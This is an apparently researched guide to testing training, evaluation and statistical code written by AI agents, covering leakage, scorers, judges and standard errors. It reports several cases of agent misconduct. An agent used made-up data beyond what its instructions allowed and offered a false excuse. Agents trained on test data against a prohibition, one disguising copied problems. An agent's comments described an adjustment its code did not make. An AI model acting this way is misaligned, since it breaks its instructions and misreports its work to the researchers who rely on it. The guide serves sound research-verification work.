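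Some tests can reveal many kinds of error. The easiest is to check the loss before training starts. A classifier that has learned nothing should give each of C classes a probability of 1/C, so its loss should be close to ln C, which is 2.30 for ten classes. A much higher loss usually means that the starting weights make the network confident for no reason, and a much lower one suggests that the correct label has leaked into the input.

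This test can't detect bad labels, since the loss starts at 2.30 even if the labels are random. It can also flag working code. Gwardys found that two standard image models, EfficientNet and MNASNet, start at two to six times ln C when set up for ten classes. Alignment researchers mostly work with models that are already trained, for which ln C is not the expected starting loss. They can instead measure the model's loss on ordinary text and compare it with the value from code they trust.

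Karpathy's next test is to train on one tiny batch, with as few as two examples, until the loss is close to zero. If a model can't do this, something is wrong with it, but a model that can may still have bugs. Gwardys planted 17 kinds of silent bug in 103 working models and compared several ways of finding them. Overfitting one batch detected 24% of the bugs. Gwardys's own tool, torchtest2, which runs up to 18 checks on a single batch and typically takes about a second, detected 78%. On 191 models from families that Gwardys had not used while developing the tool, overfitting detected 22% and torchtest2 again detected 78%.

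| Planted bug | Overfitting one batch | torchtest2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients that are not valid numbers | 98% | 96% |
| Learning rate of zero | 89% | 96% |
| Last layer missing from the optimizer | 5% | 96% |
| Layer that the model never uses | 0% | 96% |
| Attention mask ignored | 0% | 93% |
| Frozen layer that trains anyway | 0% | 89% |
| Examples in a batch mixed together | 0% | 65% |

The single-batch test catches a bug only if the bug stops the loss from falling, and most of these bugs don't. The 78% for torchtest2 is a best case, because Gwardys designed its checks for these kinds of bug. Gwardys also examined 27 silent errors from two collections of real errors and judged that only six were of a type the tool could detect. The others were in the training loop, the data pipeline, the software that coordinates GPUs and similar places outside the model.

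The single-batch test is much stronger if the researcher also checks what the model generates. Once the model has memorised a few examples, it should generate their answers from the prompts alone and then stop, using the same code as the real evaluation. A broken causal mask, doubly shifted labels or mismatched templates will usually spoil the answers even though the loss is near zero. The test won't catch a missing loss mask, because the model memorises the prompts as well as the answers.

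Shuffling the labels provides a negative control, a case where the effect must not appear. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels across the whole dataset, runs the full program and tests on held-out examples. Accuracy should fall to chance, which is 50% for two equally common classes. With 200 test examples, luck alone will often move it by three or four points, but 70% would mean that the program is passing test labels to the model. A low training loss doesn't indicate a leak, because a large network can memorise random labels. The test misses near-duplicates shared between the training and test sets, since each copy gets its own random label. Karpathy suggests a related check for whether the model uses its input, which is to replace every input with zeros and see whether the model does worse.

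In the refusal experiment, shuffling would mean pairing each refusal with a different request. If the new model refuses just as often, the gain doesn't depend on matching refusals to requests. The code may have no bug, but the chart would no longer be evidence that the model learned to respond to what people ask.

Agents can also produce code that passes every one of these tests but trains on the wrong task. *On ML Experiments* describes a case in which Claude Code was asked to replicate a paper on movie search. The paper used a language model to write realistic search queries from each film's description, but Claude filled in a fixed sentence that asked for the film by its title. Accuracy rose above 99%, and Claude carried on without investigating. In the same project, it used made-up data for full training runs, although the instructions allowed this only for trial runs. It explained that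 the download had failed, then downloaded the data successfully when told to. The loss did not reveal either problem, but reading ten of the queries would have exposed the fixed sentence.

### Comparing with code that already works

A trusted implementation is the closest thing to a test oracle for training code. The researcher gives the new code and an established library the same starting weights and the same batch, then compares the loss, the gradients and the parameters after one update. If the losses match but the gradients don't, the fault is in how the code computes gradients from the loss. The values should be close but need not be identical, because two correct programs may add numbers in a different order and round them differently.

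If no such library exists, the researcher can write a reference implementation. *Writing scientific code using agents* recommends building a "horribly slow but obviously correct" version from simple loops and checking the fast version against it. This works best when a person writes or carefully reads the slow version, because an agent that writes both may make the same assumptions in each.

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes how far an agent can get when it has a good reference to test against. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write a program that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang, and to keep testing it against CLASS, an established program for the same calculation. The target was agreement within 0.1%, which is about how closely CLASS agrees with CAMB, the other standard program.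 Claude worked for a few days with little supervision and came within 1% of CLASS across the program's various outputs. Mishra-Sharma is not a specialist in these programs and could not have written one in a reasonable time.

For part of the project, however, Claude tested the program at only one setting of the cosmological parameters. The same gap in testing allowed the meaningless 0.27 from Nguyen's agent to pass. Mishra-Sharma reports that the finished program still doesn't match CLASS acceptably in some regimes. Researchers should therefore choose the test settings themselves.

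The reference implementation may also be wrong. Until October 2024, a new training loop could have matched Hugging Face's exactly on gradient accumulation because both had the same error.

### Checks that run during training

Some errors appear only after training has begun, or only on many GPUs at once. In 2022, Hugging Face used 384 GPUs to train BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion parameters. Several GPUs held identical copies of some of its layers. Because of a bug, the optimizer limited the size of updates to these layers only on the first GPU, and the copies slowly drifted apart. The loss looked normal. According to Jiang and colleagues, nobody noticed the drift for ten days, and the developers found it only because they were investigating another problem.

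The copies should have stayed equal throughout the run. Jiang and colleagues call a rule like this a training invariant, and their tool TrainCheck derives such rules automatically. It runs programs known to work, such as official tutorials, and records their function calls and every change to the model and optimizer. It then finds rules that always held under particular conditions and checks new runs against them. When Jiang and colleagues tested it on reproductions of 20 real silent errors, TrainCheck detected 18, each within one training step of the fault taking effect. Detectors that monitored the loss, accuracy and gradient size found only two between them, both cases where the model had stopped learning altogether. TrainCheck detected a small-scale reproduction of the BLOOM error on the third step.

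People had already found and diagnosed these errors, so the 90% may not hold for errors that nobody has noticed. The false alarm rate was under 2% when TrainCheck had five or six similar programs to learn from, but it rises when the examples are a poor match. For the user whose optimizer held the wrong parameters, Jiang and colleagues took rules from a single tutorial and got 100 violations, 48 of them irrelevant. Most of the rest pointed to the optimizer, so the cause was still easy to find.

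TrainCheck missed an error that ended training too early and another that corrupted the saved model. A researcher can check for both by hand. With 3,200 examples, two passes over the data and batches of 16, the program should make 400 updates, and one line of code can stop it if the count differs. To catch the second error, the researcher can reload the saved model and confirm that its outputs are the same as before. TrainCheck does not check settings such as the learning rate. It would probably also miss a loss mask that wrongly includes the prompt, because counting the prompt in the loss breaks no general rule of training and is a mistake only if the specification excludes it.

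Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for doing well, adds reward code that can also fail silently. Anthropic avoids basing rewards on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A model rewarded for its reasoning may learn to write what looks good, which would make the reasoning less informative to researchers. But Anthropic disclosed in its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had let the reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, and it is unclear whether a person or a model wrote the faulty code.

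Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests two tests that might have caught the error, though it calls its account of what went wrong speculation. The first is to read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code receives. The reader has to know that the reasoning shouldn't be there. If 8% of episodes are faulty, the chance that all 100 samples miss the fault is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's episodes, so 100 samples would have had less than a 1% chance of including one. The second test is to change only the reasoning in an episode and see whether the reward changes by more than its usual random variation. A program can repeat this on many thousands of episodes, so it is much more likely to find a rare fault.

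## What goes wrong silently in evaluation code, and which tests reveal it?

An evaluation turns a model's behaviour into a number in four steps. The code builds a prompt for each test item, the model writes an output, a scorer marks the output, and the code aggregates the marks, usually by averaging. In the refusal experiment, the aggregate is the height of a bar in the chart. An error in any step can change that height even though the model is the same.

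A model's score can depend heavily on the maximum length allowed for its answers. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) ran the small open model Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a test of 1,319 school arithmetic problems, and varied only this limit. The model got 0.08% of the problems right with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

### Cut-off answers and wrong prompt formats

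Token limits in the middle of the range are more dangerous than ones that produce a score of 0.08%, which nobody would believe. With a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B scored 51.55%, which is plausible for a small model, but the limit had cut off 59.2% of its answers. Models that reason before answering need an even higher limit. With its reasoning mode on and the same limit, Qwen3-8B used all 256 tokens on reasoning and scored 8.4%.

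The test is to count the outputs that stopped because they hit the limit. Verma recommends raising the limit until almost none do. This takes little extra compute, because most answers end before reaching the limit. Raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens increased the average length only from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens and changed seven of the 1,319 answers.

In a safety evaluation, a short limit on reply length can make a model look safer than it is. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical safety, scores replies by the information they reveal, because some open with a disclaimer and then give dangerous details. If the limit cuts off such a reply after the disclaimer, the scorer receives only what looks like a refusal.

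Prompt format can matter as much as length. Some multiple-choice evaluations compare the probabilities a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D at one position in the text, instead of having it write an answer. Verma tested Qwen3-14B on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test on which guessing scores 25%. Three setups gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. A fourth gave 21.1%. It put the question in the model's chat template and read the letter probabilities at the first position of the reply, where this model doesn't reliably put its answer. The same mismatch lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6, so code that works for one model can be badly wrong for another in the same comparison.

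As with a wrong chat template, a model can score higher after training just because it has learned the expected format. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave coding agents ten hours to train small base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions, for particular benchmarks. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B scored 8.5% on GPQA, a science test on which guessing scores 25%. A score that far below chance usually means the scorer can't read the answers, and the paper notes that base models often get the format wrong.

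Across all seven benchmarks, the base models averaged 7.5% with the standard prompts and 18.1% with prompts that included worked examples and left out the chat template. The best agent's trained models averaged 23.2%. Changing the prompts alone therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement that the best agent achieved by training.

### Scorers that misread answers

Many scorers extract the answer with a regular expression, a pattern that matches text such as "the answer is" followed by a number. Verma scored the same saved GSM8K outputs with three patterns. Taking the last number in each reply gave 90.37%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.87%. A looser pattern that accepted several phrases and equations gave 54.59%, because it often picked up a number from the middle of the working. An agent that finds its pattern too strict may loosen it, which can make the scorer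 worse.

Errors in pattern-based scoring affect some models more than others because models format their answers differently. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), a pattern-based scorer ranked Gemma-3-27B above Qwen-3-32B on MMLU, but human markers ranked Qwen higher. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) found substantial losses across 36 models. Sometimes the pattern found no answer, and sometimes it found one but failed to match it to the reference.

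Fixing a faulty answer extractor can also leave the ranking of models almost unchanged. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that re-scoring Korean questions with a better extractor hardly changed the order of the models (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.99). The researchers also read 160 of the remaining failures and found no valid final answer in them.

The code also has to handle replies that match no pattern. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) at first gave them zero, then, after looking at how the models were responding, added more lenient rules and calculated the score both ways. The scorer in *ABCD* (2026) picks an option at random if a model gives no answer, so a model that never answered would score about 10% on questions with ten options. Parris's scanner looks for this kind of fallback, although here the paper discloses it.

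Scorers can also pass outputs that should fail. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) compared a pattern-based check of models' written explanations with a separate check of their answers. Of 1,000 explanations, 538 passed the first check and failed the second, partly because the pattern rule passed any non-empty explanation with a verdict of "benign".

### Model judges that reward the wrong thing

When replies vary too much to score by matching a pattern, researchers often use another language model as the judge. *EuroLLM-22B* reports that its judges' marks consistently had a correlation above 96% with human marks. But a judge that works on one task may fail on another. Failure First's *When Your Safety Grader Is Wrong* describes a judge that had to sort replies to attempted attacks into five categories and gave nearly all of them the same label. It was right 15% of the time, less than the 20% expected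 from guessing. Because that label counted towards the project's broader measure of attack success, the project reported that its attacks on DeepSeek-R1 always worked.

The same project had earlier used a keyword scorer and wrongly concluded that safety instructions had no effect on permissive models. Failure First's *We Were Wrong Defenses Do Work* reports that re-scoring the same 120 transcripts with a model judge showed that the instructions sharply reduced successful attacks.

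A judge can also reward answers for resembling a faulty answer key. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile account of a report on AI-written security patches, describes an example. The judge was told to treat the Linux maintainers' fix for one flaw as correct, but that fix contained a bug that the maintainers corrected one commit later. Of 400 ChatGPT patches, 129 reintroduced the bug, and the judge caught 14 of them. It caught 10 of the 119 Claude patches that did the same. The report's researchers found and disclosed these failures themselves.

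Judges that know the hypothesis may favour it. In *Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty*, Claude Code designed, ran and marked an experiment on whether models get better at reporting a planted instruction when warned that someone may have modified their inputs. The judges were Claude agents that knew what the experiment was meant to show. In the negative control, a set of runs with nothing planted, they recorded no detections. That rules out a judge that finds planted instructions everywhere, but the judges could still have been more generous to the runs with the warning when an instruction was planted. Removing the condition labels before marking would have helped, although a judge might still have recognised the condition from the reply.

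### Failed calls counted as data

Suppose an agent's script sends 200 harmful requests to a model. Thirty requests fail, and the script saves each as an empty reply. The scorer finds 34 harmful replies, so the script divides 34 by 200 and reports that 17% of replies were harmful. But the model only replied to 170 requests, so the correct rate is 34/170, or 20%.

The 20% figure is a fair estimate only if the failures were unrelated to the content of the requests. If the provider's safety filter blocked the 30 most dangerous requests, the model might have answered many of them harmfully. Had no calls failed, the rate over all 200 requests could have been anywhere from 17% (34/200) to 32% (64/200). A researcher should rerun the failed calls where possible and otherwise report how many failed.

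A three-point error can distort a comparison between two models, because the failed calls may all be calls to one of them. If both models produce harmful replies 20% of the time and 30 calls fail, all to the newly trained model, the script will report 20% for the old model and 17% for the new one, and the training will appear to have made the model safer.

Published benchmarks score blank responses in opposite ways. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, scored 41 blank responses (out of 4,012) as zero. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, labelled three (out of 37,660) as safe. A blank therefore lowers a model's score on the first benchmark and raises it on the second. Both papers disclose the choice, and there were too few blanks to matter. *BioDisclose* handles missing output more carefully. It records blocked calls separately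 from refusals, counts them as harmless in the main analysis because the user received nothing, and then repeats the analysis without them.

okuvshynov (2026), in *Using Claude Code, May 2026*, documents errors of this kind in a scorer that Claude Code wrote with Opus 4.7. The scorer tested programs that check whether a data file is valid. At first it relied on each program's exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes, and took any number except zero to mean "invalid". A program that crashes also returns such a number, so crashing on an invalid file earned full credit. The user asked for a version in which the programs print their verdict. Claude Code then ignored the exit code altogether, so a program could print a verdict, crash and still pass.

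Later, two programs scored −1 on a scale from −1 (wrong every time) to 1 (right every time) because they were timing out and the scorer marked every timeout as a wrong answer. Claude gave a plausible but wrong explanation, that the labels must be swapped. The user found the real cause by inspecting the results and asking Claude to reproduce the problem.

Placeholders can be mistaken for data too. In *I Found a Bug in My Own Paper*, Videnov (2026) retracted a claim that humans and AI models share a "universal blind spot" in dilemmas about conflict. Eleven people and more than twenty models had all scored exactly 0.150, which was a placeholder value.

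To prevent these errors, the code should save each call's status in a separate field from its response text. It should also stop if the valid and failed calls don't add up to the number attempted. A table of failures by model and condition shows whether they are spread unevenly.

### Data leakage

Even a perfect scorer gives a misleading result if the model has had access to the test. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) define data leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the thing it predicts, created by how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship won't exist in new data, so the test score is usually too high. They found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. By May 2024, Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*,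 had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. In civil war prediction, complex models seemed to beat logistic regression, a much older method, but the advantage disappeared once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage.

Their taxonomy has eight types in three groups. In the first group, the training and test data are not properly separated. In the second, the model uses information it shouldn't have. In the third, the test data don't represent the cases the claim is about, for example because they come from an earlier period than the training data. The forms below are the most likely to turn up in an agent's code.

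| Form of leakage | Example |
|---|---|
| Duplicates | The same request is in both the training and the test data |
| Preprocessing before the split | The code fills in missing values with a median computed from all the data |
| Related items on both sides | Images of one patient's tissue are in both sets |
| Features that reveal the label | A model that predicts high blood pressure has access to the patient's blood pressure drugs |
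| Tuning on the test set | A researcher tries ten settings and reports the best test score |

The taxonomy has no separate entry for tuning on the test set, although selecting features with the test data is similar. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) calls tuning on the test set multi-test leakage.

The effect of duplicates is easy to calculate. Suppose a test has 1,000 items, the model has memorised 150 of them, and it gets 60% of the rest right. Its score is (150 + 0.60 × 850) / 1,000, or 66%. If it would have got 60% of the memorised items right without having seen them, leakage has added six percentage points.

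Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured the effect of several forms of leakage on 2,047 datasets by running each analysis with and without the leak. The results were compared by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Scaling the data before the split, which textbooks commonly warn against, changed AUC by no more than 0.005. Choosing among models by their test scores raised AUC by 0.040 on average and inflated it in 92% of datasets. Duplicates had a larger effect on models that can memorise individual cases, such as decision trees. All the datasets are spreadsheet-like tables, so the effects may differ in size for language models.

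### Leakage in code that agents write

In *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, Roth (2026) argues that language models will tend to evaluate on the test set because most of the example code they learned from does so. Roth doesn't measure how often this happens, but agents have been documented writing leaky code, and *fastml* (2026) notes that such code can run without a warning.

Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *MLE-STAR*, built an agent for machine learning competitions and found leaks in the scripts its language model wrote. One script combined the training and test data before computing medians for the missing values. In a competition to predict which passengers on a fictional spaceship had been transported, the language model built input features out of the answer. Accuracy rose from 81.9% to 86.8% on the validation data, which the agent used to judge its progress, but fell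 from 80.3% to 73.4% on the real test because the answers weren't available there. To catch such leaks, Nam and colleagues had a second model check the data-processing code before each run.

Unlike Luo and colleagues' AI scientist systems, the agents in PostTrainBench sometimes trained on the test data, although their instructions prohibited it. An AI judge flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents, though Rank and colleagues acknowledge that it may have made mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of the flags in 84 runs. Some scripts openly loaded the test questions as training data, but other cases were easier to miss. One public dataset for testing function calls has a part named "train" that contains the evaluation data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often trained on it. Opus 4.6 used a general collection of coding exercises that included problems derived from the test.

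Tuning on the test set can happen gradually over a long project, even when no single line of code is wrong. In *Science at LLM Speed*, Meiklejohn (2026) had agents study improvisation in recordings of live music. The agents moved from one question to the next without holding out recordings for a final test. Meiklejohn had already described an improvisation detector on a public web page when it failed on 44 unused recordings.

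### Testing the scorer

A known-answer test gives the scorer replies whose correct marks the researcher already knows. If the right answer to a problem is 18, the replies might include "18", "$18", "18.0", a correct answer followed by another number, and a wrong answer that mentions 18 in the working. For the refusal experiment, they should include "I will not help you", a disclaimer followed by dangerous instructions, an empty reply and an error message. The scorer should mark the last two as invalid, not as refusals. The researcher should write these replies, or at least take them from real outputs, rather than leave them to the agent that wrote the scorer.

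Marking a random sample by hand, ideally without looking at the scorer's marks, finds the formats that nobody thought of. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a check of 100 outputs per model, in which the answer extractor was right at least 98% of the time. If a scorer is wrong on 5% of replies, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of its mistakes (0.95²⁰), but a sample of 100 has only a 0.6% chance. If one mark is rare, the researcher should sample each mark separately.

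A trivial baseline is a fake model that does no real work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents. Some customers ask for refunds that the rules don't allow, so leaving the database alone counts as success. In the refusal experiment, a fake model that always returns an empty reply should have a refusal rate of 0%. If the rate comes out as 100%, the code is counting failed calls as refusals.

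Shuffling the answer key tests whether the scorer uses the key. The researcher keeps the saved outputs, randomly reassigns the correct answers among the items and rescores the outputs. With 400 items split evenly between two answers, the score should fall to about 50%. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 points, so about 95% of shuffles should land between 45% and 55%. A scorer that passes every non-empty reply will give the same high score with any key. This test needs no new calls to the model, so a program can repeat it hundreds of times. It won't reveal a scorer that misses correct answers, because its score also falls when the key is shuffled.

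### Testing for leakage

An overlap search starts with exact matches between training and test items, ignoring capitals and punctuation, and then looks for long runs of shared words. For paraphrases, a program can find the most similar training item for each test item, and the researcher can read the closest pairs. In the example with 150 memorised items, scoring the overlapping and remaining items separately would give 100% and 60%. Overlapping items might be easier, so it also helps to run a model that has not trained on them.

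Agents sometimes write their own overlap filters, which need checking too. In one PostTrainBench run, Claude Opus 4.5 listed more than 70 function names from the coding test HumanEval and removed training examples that defined a function with any of those names. In another run, Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and added "_custom" to the function names. The first run's filter would have missed these copies because it looked for the exact name followed by a bracket.

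Shuffling the labels and retraining, described in the previous section for training code, can also expose a leak in data preparation, provided the researcher shuffles the labels in the raw file before any of the agent's code runs. In the spaceship competition, the code would then have built its features from the shuffled labels, and validation accuracy would probably have stayed well above 50%. The test misses a leak from a feature that was already in the raw file, like the blood pressure drugs, because shuffling breaks the feature's link to the label. To catch that kind of leak, someone who knows the subject has to check whether each feature would be available at the time of a real prediction.

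The best protection against tuning on the test set is to keep the test answers where the agent can't read them. Competitions do this, which exposed the drop from 80.3% to 73.4%. Roth has written software that allows unlimited scoring on validation data but blocks a second evaluation on the same test set. The lock applies only within one session, so an agent can bypass it by restarting and splitting the data again.

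### Looking at the data, the outputs and the marks

In *Do a sanity check on your experiments*, Reiter recommends spending an hour or two looking through random samples of the data, model outputs and evaluation results for anything strange. When Reiter's group tried to reproduce experiments from five papers, all five had problems such as code bugs or misreported numbers. In one, two systems had identical scores, which led the group to a bug in the code that prepared the systems' outputs for evaluation. Very good results are also suspicious. When a student showed Reiter a simple model with 100% accuracy on a difficult task, Reiter replied that the test data had probably leaked.

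For the refusal experiment, this could mean printing 50 rows with the full prompt, raw reply, call status and mark side by side. A reader would quickly notice blank replies marked as refusals, answers cut off mid-sentence, or a judge that gives everything the same label. Reiter accepts that the routine won't find every problem. For instance, tuning on the test set leaves every row looking normal, and the researcher can find it only by counting in the transcript how many times the agent ran the test.

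## How can a researcher check a statistical analysis that a model wrote?

AI models rarely make mistakes in simple statistical arithmetic. *Can large language models accurately compute descriptive statistics from structured datasets?* compared ChatGPT and Claude with the statistics program Stata on 624 categories of results and found no calculation errors. The only differences were in quartiles, where the models used another valid definition. In a full analysis, most of the risk comes from the AI model's other choices: which rows to drop, how to join tables, what counts as one observation, which statistical model to fit, how to calculate the standard errors and which results to report. If any of these choices is wrong, the results can still look correct.

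### How well agents do on statistical tasks

*AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) tests models on 40 tasks in Stata, R and Python. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna got 79% of the results right when they could only write code, and 97% when they could also execute it and fix what went wrong. Singh and colleagues cite these results, in which all the remaining failures were silent, meaning that the script ran but gave a wrong result. The current version of the paper covers six models and reports a rise from 84% to 97%, with most of the remaining failures silent. Running the code removed almost all the loud failures, in which the script crashed or left out a result, but only about half of the silent ones.

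AI agents do worse on harder material. *DARE* (2026) tested them on statistical tasks in R, and 682 of 1,000 runs gave an incorrect result. A search tool that helped the agents find suitable R functions cut this to 378. Wrong numerical or statistical results were the most common kind of failure both with and without the tool. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes a report in *The Economist* that an AI verifier found at least one severe error in 842 of 1,000 economics papers written by AI agents. A separate check of 100 papers accepted by top economics journals found a grave error in one in ten. *The Economist* warns that the two checks are not directly comparable, and the first count depends on the verifier's accuracy.

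The World Bank tried agents on an old version of its coding test for research assistant applicants. *Rethinking coding assessment in an AI-assisted world* reports that Copilot without the ability to run code scored 55.5% in R and 48.9% in Stata, about the level of the median applicant. Codex scored 78% and 77%, and Claude Code 80% and 81%. The agents lost marks for skipping steps that the tasks did not strictly require, such as plotting the variables and dealing with outliers and missing values, so a score of 80% doesn't mean that a fifth of the answers were wrong. The skipped steps would expose a problem like the 99s that most of Ferman and Finamor's applicants missed.

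### Dropped rows and miscoded variables

Code can mishandle missing values by treating a placeholder as a real number or by dropping incomplete rows without reporting how many. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked Claude Code and Codex to reproduce a published study of immigration and support for welfare. One of the study's income variables used 999,996 for "no answer", and the study's paper did not explain how to handle it. Without the original code, the agents had to guess at this and three similar choices, and their samples differed by up to about 1,000 respondents per outcome.

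In a smaller case from Rosidi (2026), *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets*, ChatGPT reported an average delivery time of 2.6 days, counted from shipping. The average was 6.09 days when counted from the order, which is the wait the customer experiences. Both averages leave out the 18 of 40 orders that had not been delivered, because the software skips rows without a delivery date.

A researcher can check how the analysis drops data with a log that has one line for each step that removes rows, giving the count before, the count after and the reason. The researcher should also compare the dropped rows with the ones that remain. If most of the dropped rows come from one condition of the experiment, the comparison between conditions is probably biased. Printing each variable's smallest and largest values, most common values and number of missing values will reveal an implausible value such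 as 999,996.

Some errors depend on the programming language. *Claude Code 24* describes a Stata command that replaces every value above 10 with 10. Stata treats a missing value as larger than any number, so the command turns missing values into 10s as well. Running the same cleaning steps in R or Python and comparing the results would expose the error.

A variable can also look normal but have the wrong meaning. *Seasonal Initiation of Hemodialysis*, a medical study whose researchers used Claude for data cleaning and statistics, had two such errors in its first version, one in a variable for cardiovascular disease and one in the handling of patients whose complications were unknown. The researchers found them by checking the coding of every variable against the source data. Rerunning the code would not have helped, because they had already reproduced the original estimates exactly. On a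 large dataset, a quicker check is to pick ten or twenty rows at random and follow each one by hand from the raw file to the final table.

### Joins and row counts

A join combines two tables by matching rows that share an identifier. Suppose the refusal experiment has one table with 200 replies and another that assigns each request to a category of harm. A join duplicates a reply if its request appears twice in the second table, and an inner join, a common type, drops the reply if its request is missing from that table.

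Counting rows before and after every join catches most of these errors, but duplicated and dropped rows can cancel out in the count. Say the model refused 170 of the 200 requests, or 85%. If 20 of the refused requests appear twice in the category table and 20 of the requests it didn't refuse are missing from it, the joined table still has 200 rows. But 190 of them are now refusals, so the calculated refusal rate is 95%.

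The researcher should therefore also count distinct identifiers and list the unmatched rows in each table. In this example, the number of distinct requests would fall from 200 to 180. It's safer still to have the code raise an error if an identifier that should be unique is not. Stata's `merge m:1` does this, as does the `validate` option in pandas, a Python library for handling tables. The researcher should check separately for missing identifiers, because pandas matches them with one another, and a few in each table can create many false pairs.

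When duplicate rows have different values, a researcher has to find out which value is correct, and counting rows won't show that. One of Rosidi's files was supposed to have one sales figure per region and year, but it had four rows for one region in 2012, with three different values. Deleting all but the first row would give the table the right number of rows but might leave the wrong sales figure.

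### What counts as one observation

The unit of analysis is what an analysis counts as one case. Rosidi's third file has 352 rows for 336 Olympic athletes, because each athlete has one row per event entered. Averaging height over the rows counts one athlete six times. A researcher can check the unit by writing down what one row represents and comparing the number of rows with the number of distinct people, questions or runs.

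In machine learning, the right unit of analysis depends on the claim. If the claim is that one trained model refuses more often, the unit is the request. If the claim is that this kind of training increases refusals, the unit is the training run, because another run with a different random seed would produce a somewhat different model. Two hundred test requests to one model therefore count as a single observation of the training method.

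The variation between identical runs can be larger than the effect being measured. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) tested three coding agents, each with two models, on building predictors of flight delays. It ran each of the six agent-model pairings 52 times with the same data, prompt and budget. The typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107 AUC, while the averages of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095. A researcher who ran each pairing once could easily have ranked them in the wrong order.

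### Standard errors for related results

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if the researcher repeated the study. The usual formula assumes that the observations are independent. Evaluations often break this assumption because they sample several answers to each question, and a model that gets a question right once will probably get it right again.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions ten times each and gets 60% of the 1,000 answers right. Treating the answers as independent gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 1.55 percentage points. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.5, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, and the 1,000 answers carry as much information as about 182 independent ones. The correct standard error is 1.55 × √5.5, or about 3.6 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 67%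 instead of 57% to 63%.

The simplest remedy is to average the ten answers to each question and calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. To compare two models on the same questions, the researcher can take the difference for each question and treat those 100 differences as the data. Sampling more answers per question barely helps. Even with unlimited answers, the standard error would only fall to about 3.5 points, whereas doubling the number of questions would lower it to 2.6.

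A confidence interval can be much too narrow if the analysis treats trials that share a task as independent. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested whether agents notice when a tool gives them a bad result. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with explicit errors, but in only 58.8% of trials with silently corrupted values. The second figure comes from 374 trials, many of which shared a task. If the trials were independent, the 95% interval would be about 54% to 64%, but the paper's interval, which accounts for the shared tasks, is 45.7% to 71.2%.

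An agent may describe the right method but use a different one. In an example from Singh and colleagues, an agent writes in a comment that the standard errors account for similarities between people in the same village, but the code below it makes no such adjustment. The researcher can catch this error by recalculating one standard error from the averages for each village or question. If the agent's figure is much smaller, its code has probably treated related observations as independent.

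### Models whose assumptions nobody tested

A 2026 study tested Anthropic's Claude agent in 27 runs on the records of 7,802 patients with an eye disease. According to Yesil's (2026) news coverage, all nine of the agent's statistical plans chose the right framework, and its survival estimates were nearly identical to the reference values in the 17 runs that finished. Two runs had major errors in their final output, and only eight of the 17 written summaries were fully satisfactory. Yesil says in the same article, *AI agents fail at independent clinical data analysis*, that agents fail at the actual maths, which is a harsher verdict than these results support.

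The primary paper, *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, focuses more on assumptions and interpretation. The agent used Cox models, which estimate a hazard ratio, a comparison of how quickly an event, such as a loss of vision, happens in two groups. A basic Cox model assumes that this ratio stays the same over time. If a treatment halves the risk in the first year and doubles it afterwards, the model still gives one ratio, which may be close to 1. The agent mentioned the assumption in only one of the 27 runs and never tested it, although the data violated it. When the researchers later asked explicitly for the test, the agent ran it in 17 of 18 runs. A researcher should therefore ask by name for tests of a statistical model's assumptions.

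In some summaries, the agent also reported hazard ratios for vision in the wrong direction and wrote a plausible explanation for the reversal. A researcher can catch this kind of error by comparing the raw percentages in the two groups before looking at the statistical model. Adjusting for other variables can legitimately reverse a difference, but this is uncommon enough to need an explanation.

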